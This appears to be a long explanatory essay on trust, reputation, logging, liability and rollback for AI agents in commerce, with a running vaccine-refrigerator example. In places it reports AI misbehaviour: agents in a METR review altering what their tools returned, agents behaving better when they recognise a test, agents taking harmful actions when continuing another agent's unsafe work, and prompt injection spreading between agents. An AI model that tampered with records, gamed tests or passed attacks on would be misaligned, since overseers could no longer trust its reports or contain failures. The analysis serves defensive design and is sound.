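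Friedman and Resnick (1998), in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a convention in which newcomers, including honest ones, "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established traders. They proved that no stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation than this convention when many people trade with random partners, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes.

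The dues have to limit what a newcomer can steal. A discount wouldn't do this, because a newcomer who had to sell at £1,200 would make no profit from an honest sale but almost £1,200 by shipping junk. Restricting the newcomer to small sales, or holding the payment until the buyer has tested the machine, would work better.

An entry fee lets buyers trust newcomers immediately, but Friedman and Resnick note that it shuts out people who would earn too little to recover it. They also describe free pseudonyms that nobody can replace. A cheat would be unable to escape his bad reputation but would not have to reveal his legal name. Someone would have to make sure that nobody got two pseudonyms.

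### Fake customers and patient frauds

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by creating false identities. Say ten real customers have given the reseller an average of 60 out of 100. If he sets up 30 fake clinics and each gives him 100, his average rises to 90. He can use the same accounts to give his rivals zero.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A trusted agency could certify identities, but it would have to ensure that each party got only one, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for this. Company registers help, but a determined fraudster can register several companies.

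Bought ratings are harder to detect. If the reseller gives £20 back to customers who praise him, every reviewer is still a different person who bought something.

A patient fraudster doesn't need false ratings. He can sell fifty £20 thermometers honestly, collect fifty good reviews, and then take £1,600 for a refrigerator that doesn't exist. His record is genuine, but he had little to gain by cheating on any of those sales, and together they came to £1,000, less than the price of the refrigerator. A buyer should therefore look at the value of past sales as well as their number.

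### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for blockchain registries in which anyone can register an agent and customers can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch early in 2026 until 13 May. They also collected payment records and the files that the registrations and ratings linked to.

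| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
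| Median cost of lifting an agent's score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues concluded that the registry, as it stood, could not serve as a trust signal. Even honest ratings were hard to combine because some reviewers scored agents from 0 to 5, others scored them from 0 to 100, and some used the same field to record revenue in dollars. The registry summarizes ratings with a plain average and puts almost no limit on their values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

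The flags are the weakest part of the study. They mark reviewers whose accounts trace back to the same source of money, which is suspicious but could also happen if a company funded its customers' accounts. The lack of evidence behind the ratings is a firmer finding. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had made a payment of the type that agents there usually accept. Some of the others may have paid in another way or tried a free service, but a buyer can't tell which.

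The sums at stake were also small. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70. The percentages come from a young market full of placeholders, so they may not hold where agents sell goods as expensive as refrigerators. But the market is growing quickly. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain markets by October.

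An early draft of the *ERC-8004* standard (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. The version that Xiong and colleagues studied lets anyone rate an agent except its owner or operator. The old rule would have kept out false complaints from rivals, but it would also have let a dishonest reseller choose his reviewers.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, a cap on the influence of each source of funds, and a verifiable payment or task behind every rating. Requiring a payment alone isn't enough, because the reseller can buy from himself through a fake clinic and get the money back. The requirement works better if a marketplace takes a commission. At 5 per cent, each fake £1,600 sale would cost him £80, and thirty would cost £2,400, twice the extra profit from one fraud.

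### Trust scores and trust limits

Some proposals use an agent's record to limit what it can spend. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 100 for agents that make payments. The score gives equal weight to five factors: verified code, the share of past payments that went through without trouble, consistent behaviour, time in operation and a lack of anomalies. It then adds bonus points for successful payments. The document is Sharif's own proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard, and his company makes software for it.

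An agent with 20 points could spend up to $10 per payment, and one with 80 could spend up to $50,000. Sharif sets a minimum time at each level to make it harder to build up a score for a later fraud. The second-highest level allows at most $1,000 per payment, so the clinic's new agent could not buy the refrigerator for at least 51 days. After that, it could spend more than twenty times the refrigerator's price in a single payment.

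Sharif accepts that a patient fraudster could reach the top level in about 60 days, but suggests that running an honest operation for that long may cost more than the fraud would bring in. This is doubtful for software, which can make small honest purchases for months with hardly any human labour. The proposal also hides the five components from the public so that attackers can't work on the weakest one. But an agent's owner can see them, and a dishonest owner is one of the attackers Sharif has in mind.

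Zhang and colleagues' system, AgentValve, caps losses without trying to identify the fakes. Each participant states how much it will risk on each party it knows, and a payment needs a path of such trust from buyer to seller. If the clinic trusts a hospital for £1,000 and the hospital trusts the reseller for £500, the clinic can pay the reseller at most £500 along that path. A thousand fake hospitals vouching for the reseller would not raise that limit, because no honest party has extended any trust to them. Each payment ties up the trust it relied on. Good feedback frees that trust for reuse, while bad feedback removes it permanently.

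In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the cap. Approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is trivial when buying a refrigerator but too much for a purchase worth less than a cent. The system must start with a group of participants that everyone assumes are honest, and a new seller, even an honest one, has to pay one of them for its first link. A clinic whose paths add up to £500 can't buy a £1,600 refrigerator, even if the clinic is trustworthy.

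Whoever calculates a score could bend the rules for friends. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a protocol that would let anyone check for this by recalculating the score from published data. The rules might require at least 101 qualified members in at least four independent groups, with no group holding more than a third of the voting weight. Independence is measured by who endorses whom, because fake members can describe themselves however they like.

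Outsiders can check by recalculation whether the network meets its rules, but each agent's trust score still comes from a registry run by Kroehl's own organisation. That registry held only dozens of agents in June 2026, and nobody had tested its defences against a large attack. Recalculation also can't correct false data, so an ERC-8004 average that anyone can recompute will still include the fake ratings.

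### When the seller is software

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) notes that an agent can outlive a model version, and its ratings can too. If the reseller's agent described 200 refrigerators accurately but switched to a cheaper model last night, those sales are weak evidence of how accurately it will describe the next one. They are still good evidence about the reseller, who chose both models. A marketplace could keep a long-term record for the reseller and a separate one for each version of its agent.

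*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) asks which of two copies of an agent is the original. For a marketplace, the practical question is which copies inherit the ratings. If the reseller makes ten copies of a well-rated agent and each starts with the full record, he can cheat through one and keep using the other nine. If all ten share one record, a fraud by any of them counts against the rest.

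It also makes sense for copies of an agent to share a record because they have the same faults. If one copy misreads a certain warranty clause, the others probably will too, so a single complaint can warn thousands of buyers. Good results are less informative. Ten thousand trouble-free sales by copies of one agent are weaker evidence than ten thousand independent trials, since all of them may have involved easy cases.

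The incentive to keep a good reputation affects people more than software. It may have no effect on an agent, but the reseller who picks the agent's model and writes its instructions cares about his income. Bad ratings should therefore stay on his record when he retires the agent that earned them.

### Ratings, tests and certificates

Agents are much cheaper to test than people. A buyer can't put a salesman through a thousand staged sales, but it can put an agent through them overnight. At the costs Chen and colleagues measured for research questions, a thousand tasks would total between about $15 and $2,200, depending on the model. Tests can also include rare situations, such as a forged invoice, that might not come up in years of ordinary trade. An agent needs no history to be tested, so an honest newcomer can take the tests on its first day.

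But a good test result applies only to the version tested, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Testing the agent also doesn't show whether its owner will ship the machine. Ratings from verified sales are better evidence of that, because the reseller could have made money by cheating in those sales but did not.

With certification, small clinics don't each have to run their own tests. The certifier can also inspect things that customers never see, such as the reseller's accounts or repair workshop. It has a reputation to protect, but as with the reseller, this keeps it honest only if it expects to earn more from honest work than from selling easy certificates. That condition may well fail if sellers pay the fees and buyers rarely learn about bad certificates, as the TRUSTe seal suggests.

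For the refrigerator, the clinic should look for test results on the current version of the reseller's agent and a record of verified sales under the company's name, at prices near £1,600. If the company has only ever sold thermometers, the clinic should keep its money in escrow even if the score is high.

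## Records, liability and compensation when things go wrong

Suppose the refrigerator passes its week of temperature readings, the reseller gets his money from escrow, and two weeks later the compressor fails with £10,000 of vaccines inside. The clinic now needs recourse, a way for someone harmed by an agent to get correction or compensation. Recourse has four parts: evidence of what happened, a rule on who is responsible, a way to pay, and a way to undo whatever can still be undone.

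Agents often leave poor evidence. Fisher and McCormack (2026) point out in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that agents have no reliable way to record the terms they negotiate. If the reseller's agent promised a 90-day guarantee and each side's own notes differ, nobody can tell whose are right. A signed offer would settle that dispute, but it wouldn't show what either agent did before or after signing.

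### Logs that expose tampering

The firm that runs an agent normally keeps the agent's log, and it may have to pay if the log reveals a mistake. Agents have also tampered with records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which tests AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tools returned.

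A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible by hashing each record together with the hash of everything before it. If *T*ₙ is the *n*th record, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, then

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*T*ₙ)).

Say the first record is the manager's £2,000 limit, the second is the reseller's offer and the third is the payment. If someone later changes the limit to £3,000, all three hashes change.

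Someone who controls the whole log could make that edit and then recompute every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. The clinic can also keep a signed checkpoint, which contains the latest hash, the number of records so far and a signature from the logging software. A rewritten log won't reproduce the saved hash. Operators can still erase personal data without breaking the chain, because the chain in *aiAuthZ* covers only a hash of each record's contents.

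An unbroken hash chain doesn't show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, protects the events it records but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. It is therefore easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than that it followed one. A single authenticated payment to a forbidden account proves a violation, but proving that no such payment occurred requires independent records that would have captured it.

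The services an agent contacts could supply those records. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for what it received, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The clinic could then collect receipts from its bank and the courier without relying on its agent's supplier. But this covers only services that agree to issue receipts, and a dishonest reseller has little reason to issue them.

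### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a compensation scheme on a log of this kind. In verifiable agent insurance, the provider that supplies an agent puts money behind specific promises about its behaviour. For the clinic's agent, it would work like this:

1. Promise. The provider promises that the agent will pay only accounts on an approved list. It writes this rule as a program and sets a payout, say £2,000. It records the payout and a hash of the rule on a blockchain, so it can't quietly change either.
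2. Deposit. The provider puts enough money for at least one payout into a smart contract.
3. Log. The software that connects the model to its tools records each action and approval. Before each action, it sends the clinic a signed checkpoint announcing what the agent is about to do, and waits until the clinic's software has stored it. It signs another checkpoint after each record.
4. Challenge. If the clinic spots a payment to a strange account, it files a claim with its newest checkpoint and a bond. The provider then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier.
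5. Payout. The verifier checks the log against the hashes and runs the rule on it. If the agent broke the promise, the clinic gets £2,000 and its bond back. It also wins if the log is missing or doesn't match. Otherwise the provider gets the bond.

In one test, the provider deleted a forbidden action from its log before committing the log to the blockchain. The user's claim succeeded only with a signed checkpoint.

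Hua and colleagues then measured how many violations such rules would catch on three benchmarks: AgentDojo, where agents are attacked with hidden instructions; τ³-bench, where they handle customer service for an airline and a shop; and ClawsBench, where they do office tasks.

| Test | Runs with a violation | Caught with original records | Caught with better-structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93% | Not retested |
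| τ³-bench | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall figures depend heavily on AgentDojo, where most rules only require checking a recipient against a list. In customer service, the agents' original records did not show most violations because customers gave their approval in ordinary conversation. Detection improved once the agent had to request approval for an exact action and the software stored the answer. The reference labels for τ³-bench and ClawsBench are uncertain because three language models voted on them. In a sample of 30 ClawsBench runs, the models found only one of the five violations that human reviewers found.

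The rules also flagged 6.7 per cent of the runs without a violation, or 7.4 per cent with the better records. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and typed her address in the message, but the rules flagged the email because her address wasn't on the approved list. If every false alarm led to a successful claim, a £10,000 payout would cost the provider an average of about £700 for each run without a violation. Large payouts therefore need narrower rules than these tests used.

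The scheme depends above all on honest recording. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs their logging software correctly everywhere the agent can act, and that the agent can't bypass it. They don't assume that the provider will preserve the log honestly, since the checkpoints guard against later tampering. But a provider that leaves one tool unlogged escapes the scheme, and a log of a computer command doesn't show which files the command deleted. A provider could also provoke a violation in its own session and pay the deposit to itself before real customers claim it.

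This insurance wouldn't pay for the vaccines, because the clinic's agent didn't break a promise by buying a machine that later failed. The clinic has to seek compensation from the reseller or an ordinary insurer.

### When an agent's deal binds its principal

An agent can't be liable for anything under existing US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes. Its principal generally has to honour the deals the agent makes. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Massachusetts's version, in the General Court's *Section 14*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms or knew what the agents were doing.

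The act dates from 1999 and was drafted with simpler programs in mind. It lets a person undo an error she makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. A customer who types 10 instead of 1 into a shop's ordering system may therefore be able to cancel, but if her own agent orders 10 by mistake, she has to rely on the general law of mistake.

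UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade-law commission, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. Like the American act, it upholds contracts that no person reviewed. Even when an automated system's action has a surprising result, the model law attributes the action to whoever the parties agreed should answer for it or, if they didn't agree on anyone, to the person who used the system to perform it.

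An optional article limits the rule. The other side can't rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. If the clinic's agent mistakenly offered £16,000 for the £1,600 refrigerator, the reseller should realise that the price was a mistake, so he couldn't hold the clinic to the offer. If the agent paid £2,000 for a worn-out machine, the clinic would probably be bound by the purchase, because people often overpay for used equipment. The article would probably also protect the clinic if the reseller had hidden an instruction in his listing, since he would know that the clinic didn't expect the result.

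The model law leaves liability to other rules and doesn't cover claims against the firm that supplied the agent. Businesses can fill some of these gaps by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers standard terms, but in May it was still a working draft that the European Law Institute had not adopted.

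The reseller is also responsible for what his agent tells buyers, so he can't blame the software if it calls an untested refrigerator "fully tested". Air Canada lost a 2024 case in which it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

### Who bears a mistaken payment

American rules on electronic transfers protect consumers against unauthorised payments. *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors* explains that a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. But according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a customer who gives an agent her login details is presumed to have authorised its payments, even those she didn't intend. She is responsible for them unless she had told the bank that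 the agent's access had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. These rules cover only consumers' accounts, so a clinic with a business account couldn't use them.

Goodwin, a law firm, considers liability for agents' payments largely settled between customers and banks. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) believes it is unclear how existing protections apply to agents. The uncertainty seems greatest when the customer signed a mandate with a limit instead of sharing a password. A payment above that limit looks much more like an unauthorised one. But PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that the bank may never have seen the limit. It is also unclear who started a payment that a thief caused by prompt injection.

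Banks are using their terms to make customers bear the losses their AI agents cause. In November, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for how their agents handle their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports.

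Card payments usually give the buyer a better chance of a refund, because she can dispute a charge if the goods never arrive or the seller misdescribed them. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputes, reports that Visa's October rules add duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules for agents' purchases. The clinic has an ordinary complaint if the reseller advertised a drinks cooler as a vaccine refrigerator, but a weak one if the clinic's own agent misread an honest listing, because the reseller did nothing wrong.

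The clinic could then seek compensation from its agent's provider, but it is unlikely to recover much. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the clinic paid £20 a month under such terms, it could normally recover at most £240, about 2 per cent of the £11,600 it lost on the refrigerator and vaccines.

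### Paying for the vaccines

Even if the reseller refunds the full £1,600, the clinic is still £10,000 short. It could sue him for the vaccines, but terms of sale often exclude knock-on losses of this kind, and his company may have no money.

Insurance would be more dependable. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the refrigerator ruins the stock, fair cover for the vaccines costs

0.01 × £10,000 = £100,

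before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. With that cover and a guaranteed refund of the price, the clinic keeps nearly £300 of its expected gain of about £400. At a 10 per cent chance of a fault, the cover would cost £1,000, more than the £800 that the whole sale creates. Insurance doesn't make a bad refrigerator worth buying.

An insurer that may have to pay £10,000 if a refrigerator fails has a stronger motive to inspect it than a certifier paid by the reseller. The insurer could charge less for a refrigerator with a sealed thermometer and a good service record, so the clinic could learn something about the machine's reliability from the price of cover. The insurer would also want the clinic to bear part of any loss, so that the clinic still tests the machine before loading it.

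### Losses too small to dispute

For very small payments, a claim can cost more than the loss. Srivastava and Paul report a median payment of 0.7 cents, and a human review costs 143 times that. Automation doesn't fully solve this, because in Hua and colleagues' tests, filing a claim and recording the verdict also cost about 0.7 cents in blockchain fees.

Random checks could work better. Suppose a marketplace reviews one payment in 10,000, at about $1 each. That adds a hundredth of a cent to each payment, or 1.4 per cent of the median payment of $0.007. A seller who cheats on every payment of that size gains an average of $70 between checks, so a fine of more than $70 makes cheating unprofitable if the reviewer always spots it. The marketplace would need a deposit from each seller to be sure of collecting the fine. It could also automatically refund every buyer whose payment shows the same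 fault, so that nobody has to file a claim for less than a cent.

### What can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a rollback that puts everything back exactly as it was. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

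Few important actions meet all three. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These are draft judgements, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 matched. In most of the disagreements, the review put the tool in a less reversible class.

When exact restoration is impossible, a compensating action may still reduce the harm. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes pairing each step of a task with another that counteracts it, such as a booking with a cancellation, and requiring explicit permission for steps that have no such counterpart. In the refrigerator sale, the possibilities would look like this:

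| Action | Can the clinic undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Its agent changes a private stock list | Yes, from a saved copy | Nothing, if nobody has used the list |
| Its agent pays by card | Often, through a refund | Fees and a delay |
| Its agent pays in cryptocurrency | Only if the recipient sends the money back | The whole loss |
| Its agent reveals the £2,000 limit | No | The reseller knows the limit |
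| A robot unplugs the old refrigerator | It can restore the power | Spoiled vaccines |

Restoring even a private list from a saved copy can do damage. If a nurse has added a delivery since the agent's mistake, restoring the list will erase her entry. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, merging the versions preserved later work in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed another decision.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that first tries to restore what an agent damaged, then pays for the remaining loss from a deposit. In tests on a simulated database, it reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repair alone. An ordinary escrow service using the same payment rule did equally well, so the blockchain mattered only if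 the parties didn't trust whoever held the money. The system excludes information leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects because nobody can reliably repair them or measure the loss in advance.

Rollback is also rare in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents that keep memory over time. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends marking the steps that a program can't undo, because an "undo" button that reverses only some of an agent's steps gives a false sense of safety.

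Easy rollbacks of an agent's actions can make people careless. Chan and colleagues warn that if someone else bore the cost of undoing mistakes, developers would have less reason to build good oversight and users would have less reason to watch their agents. They suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay a premium or part of the loss.

### Reporting incidents

The incident reports that Chan and colleagues want would also cover harmful behaviour that an agent witnesses between two others. If the clinic's agent finds a false bank account in a listing, a report could warn other buyers within minutes. A useful report would identify the agent's version, the tools it used and the relevant log records, but leave out patients' and customers' details. Someone would have to check each report, because a reseller could file false ones about his rivals.

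Insurers need these reports too. The £100 premium is based on a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous fault, and an insurer would need to see about 300 trouble-free sales to be reasonably confident that the true rate was no higher. No clinic buys that many refrigerators, so the insurer has to combine figures from many buyers. Firms have a reason not to report their own failures, but an insurer or marketplace could make prompt reporting a condition of cover.

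Reports can also show that separate losses have the same cause. An insurer that charges 1,000 clinics £100 each collects £100,000, enough for the ten £10,000 claims it expects. If all the clinics use the same agent, and an update causes it to misread the temperature ratings of a popular refrigerator, 100 clinics might lose their vaccines in the same week. The insurer would owe £1 million.

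## The argument that missing trust infrastructure could lead to catastrophe

In this argument, a catastrophe is a failure that kills many people, deprives a whole country of an essential service such as electricity or payments for days or longer, or permanently takes powerful AI systems out of human control. If one bad update spoils the vaccines in 100 clinics, the insurer loses £1 million and the clinics restock, which is a costly accident but not a catastrophe.

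The worry about catastrophe concerns failures in which one cause leads to many losses, or in which nobody can reverse the harm. Ordinary fraud can be very large without being a catastrophe. Qasim's *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission* cites FBI figures that put cybercrime losses above $20 billion in 2025, including $893 million that Americans lost to AI-driven scams. The average loss across the 22,364 AI-related complaints was about $40,000, enough to ruin some families. But these were thousands of separate crimes, and the banks, courts and insurers that deal with such losses kept working.

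ARIA warns of catastrophic failures but doesn't set out the steps that would lead to one. The argument needs four premises:

1. Agents will hold consequential powers and be densely connected.
2. Making each agent safe does not make their interactions safe.
3. Without shared ways to identify, limit and trace agents, failures will spread faster than people can stop them.
4. Some of those failures would be very large or irreversible.

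Together these describe a route to catastrophe, but they leave open how likely it is and whether building the infrastructure would block it.

### Powers and connections

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported that groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. They expected such groups to be used next in energy and transport networks, partly because an agent that acts on its own has a competitive advantage over a system that waits for a person.

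This is a forecast about people's choices, and people can choose otherwise. Several large American banks stopped outside agents from moving money after noticing them in customers' accounts. A power company can likewise keep agents away from its controls.

Connections are harder to refuse, because operators don't always know that their agents can communicate. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 set-ups for running and testing agents and found that some supposedly separate runs could communicate. In one set-up, the researchers passed messages between two compartments that the software had created with its default settings. Turning off the receiving compartment's network blocked the messages.

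### Safe agents, unsafe combinations

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, for example when two robots delivering to the same clinic block its loading bay. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have suited them all better. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a price-fixing cartel.

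Conflict gives the clearest support for the second premise. Suppose 100 clinics need a vaccine refrigerator during a heatwave and only 60 are for sale. The agents for 30 clinics act first, and each buys two in case one breaks down. That leaves 70 clinics without a refrigerator, whereas only 40 would have gone without if each buyer had taken one. Every agent served its principal loyally and stayed within its mandate, so there is no faulty agent to fix. People hoard too, but agents could buy the whole supply before anyone noticed the shortage. A seller could limit each clinic to one refrigerator if it could tell which agents worked for the same clinic.

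Agents can also behave worse when working with other agents than when working alone. Wu and colleagues tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios they had built. The agents took harmful actions 0 to 5 per cent of the time on normal tasks, but 40 to 95 per cent of the time when told to continue another agent's unsafe, half-finished work. The second rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked for the same harmful action. Testing these agents only on normal tasks would have made them seem safe.

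The experiment probably exaggerates what happens when strangers' agents meet. A deliberately modified model wrote the unsafe work, and the researchers placed it in the agent's own history, where it carries more authority than an incoming message. They also did not show one agent passing the behaviour to a second and a third without help.

Harm can also build up without any unsafe instruction. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. It got about 96 per cent right at first and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Current models would probably lose less accuracy. A signed copy of the original would let the last reader check the facts.

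Wu and colleagues' experiment seems to show only that developers test too narrowly, since a truly safe agent would refuse unsafe work no matter who started it. Narrow testing doesn't explain the refrigerator shortage, where better agents would have bought the spares even faster.

### What the flash crash does and doesn't support

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, as high-frequency trading programs bought and sold in response to one another. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies found that these programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

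The crash is a fair example of programs that each work as designed but together produce a result nobody wanted. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that such a cascade can spread without anything copying itself between machines. Other traders spread the damage by responding correctly to incorrect prices or news. Checking signatures wouldn't stop this, because nobody has forged anything.

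The crash only partly supports the argument for trust infrastructure. The exchanges already knew which firms were trading, so a lack of identification wasn't the problem. A temporary halt in trading gave the market time to settle, and prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. The recovery supports shared limits more than shared identities, but agents that buy refrigerators from thousands of separate websites have no exchange that could halt trading.

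### How fast a failure can spread

Suppose an attacker compromises one agent, which then sends the same malicious text to *k* others. If each of them gives way with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the first agent compromises

*R* = *kp*

others on average. Each of those compromises *R* more, so the expected total, including the first, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*),

as long as *R* is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit.

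| Agents reached | Chance of success | Average compromised by each | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 1.6 | Keeps growing |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.008 | 1.6 | Keeps growing |

At 1.6, the tenth round compromises about 110 agents on average and the twentieth about 12,000. If each round takes a minute, twenty rounds take less time than most firms would need to get the right people on a call. About a third of these outbreaks die out by themselves, usually because the first few agents happen to compromise no others. Growth also slows once most of the agents within reach have already received the text.

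The third row shows that quick tracing could stop the outbreak after about five agents, if someone identifies each compromised agent and cancels its credentials after it has contacted 10 others instead of 20. The last row illustrates a point from *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that making agents ten times as resistant does not help if each one can reach ten times as many others. A forum that every agent reads is therefore especially risky. In that paper's analysis, such a forum put even the most resistant model studied past the threshold once there were more than ten agents.

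The success rates in the table are plausible. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models, with success rates from 0.5 per cent on the most robust model to 8.5 per cent on the least robust. With 20 contacts, the threshold is 5 per cent, so some models fall on each side of it. But the attackers could see the whole conversation, which a stranger's agent usually can't. Getting an agent to do one harmful thing is also different from getting it to pass the attack on.

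Two firms could each show that a compromise would die out among their own agents, and still see one spread once those agents start trading with each other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an illustrative example with two groups of agents, one well connected and one more isolated. Each compromised agent in the connected group compromises an average of 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated one. Each compromised agent in the isolated group compromises 0.45 in its own group and 0.55 in the connected one. Both within-group rates are below 1, so a compromise would die out in either group alone. When the groups interact, the combined rate is 1.092 and the compromise spreads. Isolating messages and removing compromised agents sooner lowers the combined rate to 0.381.

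Firms may not need a shared system for stopping agents. A firm can cut off its own agents without waiting for an industry standard, and defenders can use AI to keep up. A shared system also creates a new danger. If one forged warning could cancel the credentials of every copy of a popular agent, an attacker could stop thousands of clinics from ordering supplies without compromising any of their agents. The case for a shared system is strongest when a failure spreads from one firm to another, because the second firm has to know what to block and whom to call.

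### When every copy has the same fault

The calculation assumed that each agent resists or gives way independently. Agents that run on the same model don't.

Suppose a million agents share a model, the attacker starts with an agent of his own, and attacks succeed 3 per cent of the time on average. That average could mean that each agent has its own 3 per cent chance of giving way, in which case the expected total is 2.5. It could also mean that 3 per cent of attacks work on every copy and the other 97 per cent work on none. If an attack can reach them all, the expected total is then

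0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 1,000,001 ≈ 30,001.

A test that reports only the average failure rate can't distinguish copies that fail independently from copies that fail together. If they fail together, then once one has failed, the chance that the next will fail rises from 3 per cent to close to 100. Real agents fall somewhere in between, since copies of one model have different instructions and tools.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, develop this point for banks in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. A bank that makes many unrelated loans can count on most of them being repaid, but adding more agents that share a model doesn't reduce the risk from a fault in that model. A large population of agents is also a better target, because the attacker's possible gain grows with the number of agents while the effort needed to find the fault may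 not. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this risk, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their figures are illustrative, so they show how the risk behaves but not how large it is.

Qasim notes that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has published sound practices for institutions adopting AI. Each bank needs good practices, but even if every bank governed its agents carefully, they could all still depend on the same model.

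Using several models gives only partial protection. In the prompt-injection competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44 to 81 per cent of the time. Variety can also bring in weaker models. If 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed against each agent, and each agent reaches 20 others, *R* is 0.1. If half the agents switch to a model against which 8.5 per cent of attacks succeed, *R* rises to 0.9. The switch protects half the population from a fault in the better model, but makes everyday outbreaks much larger.

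Credentials do little against a fault shared by many copies of a model, since every faulty copy passes its identity check. But they could show how many agents depend on one model and help operators find the affected copies. Hammond and colleagues also recommend releasing updates gradually, so that a bad one reaches only a few agents at first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

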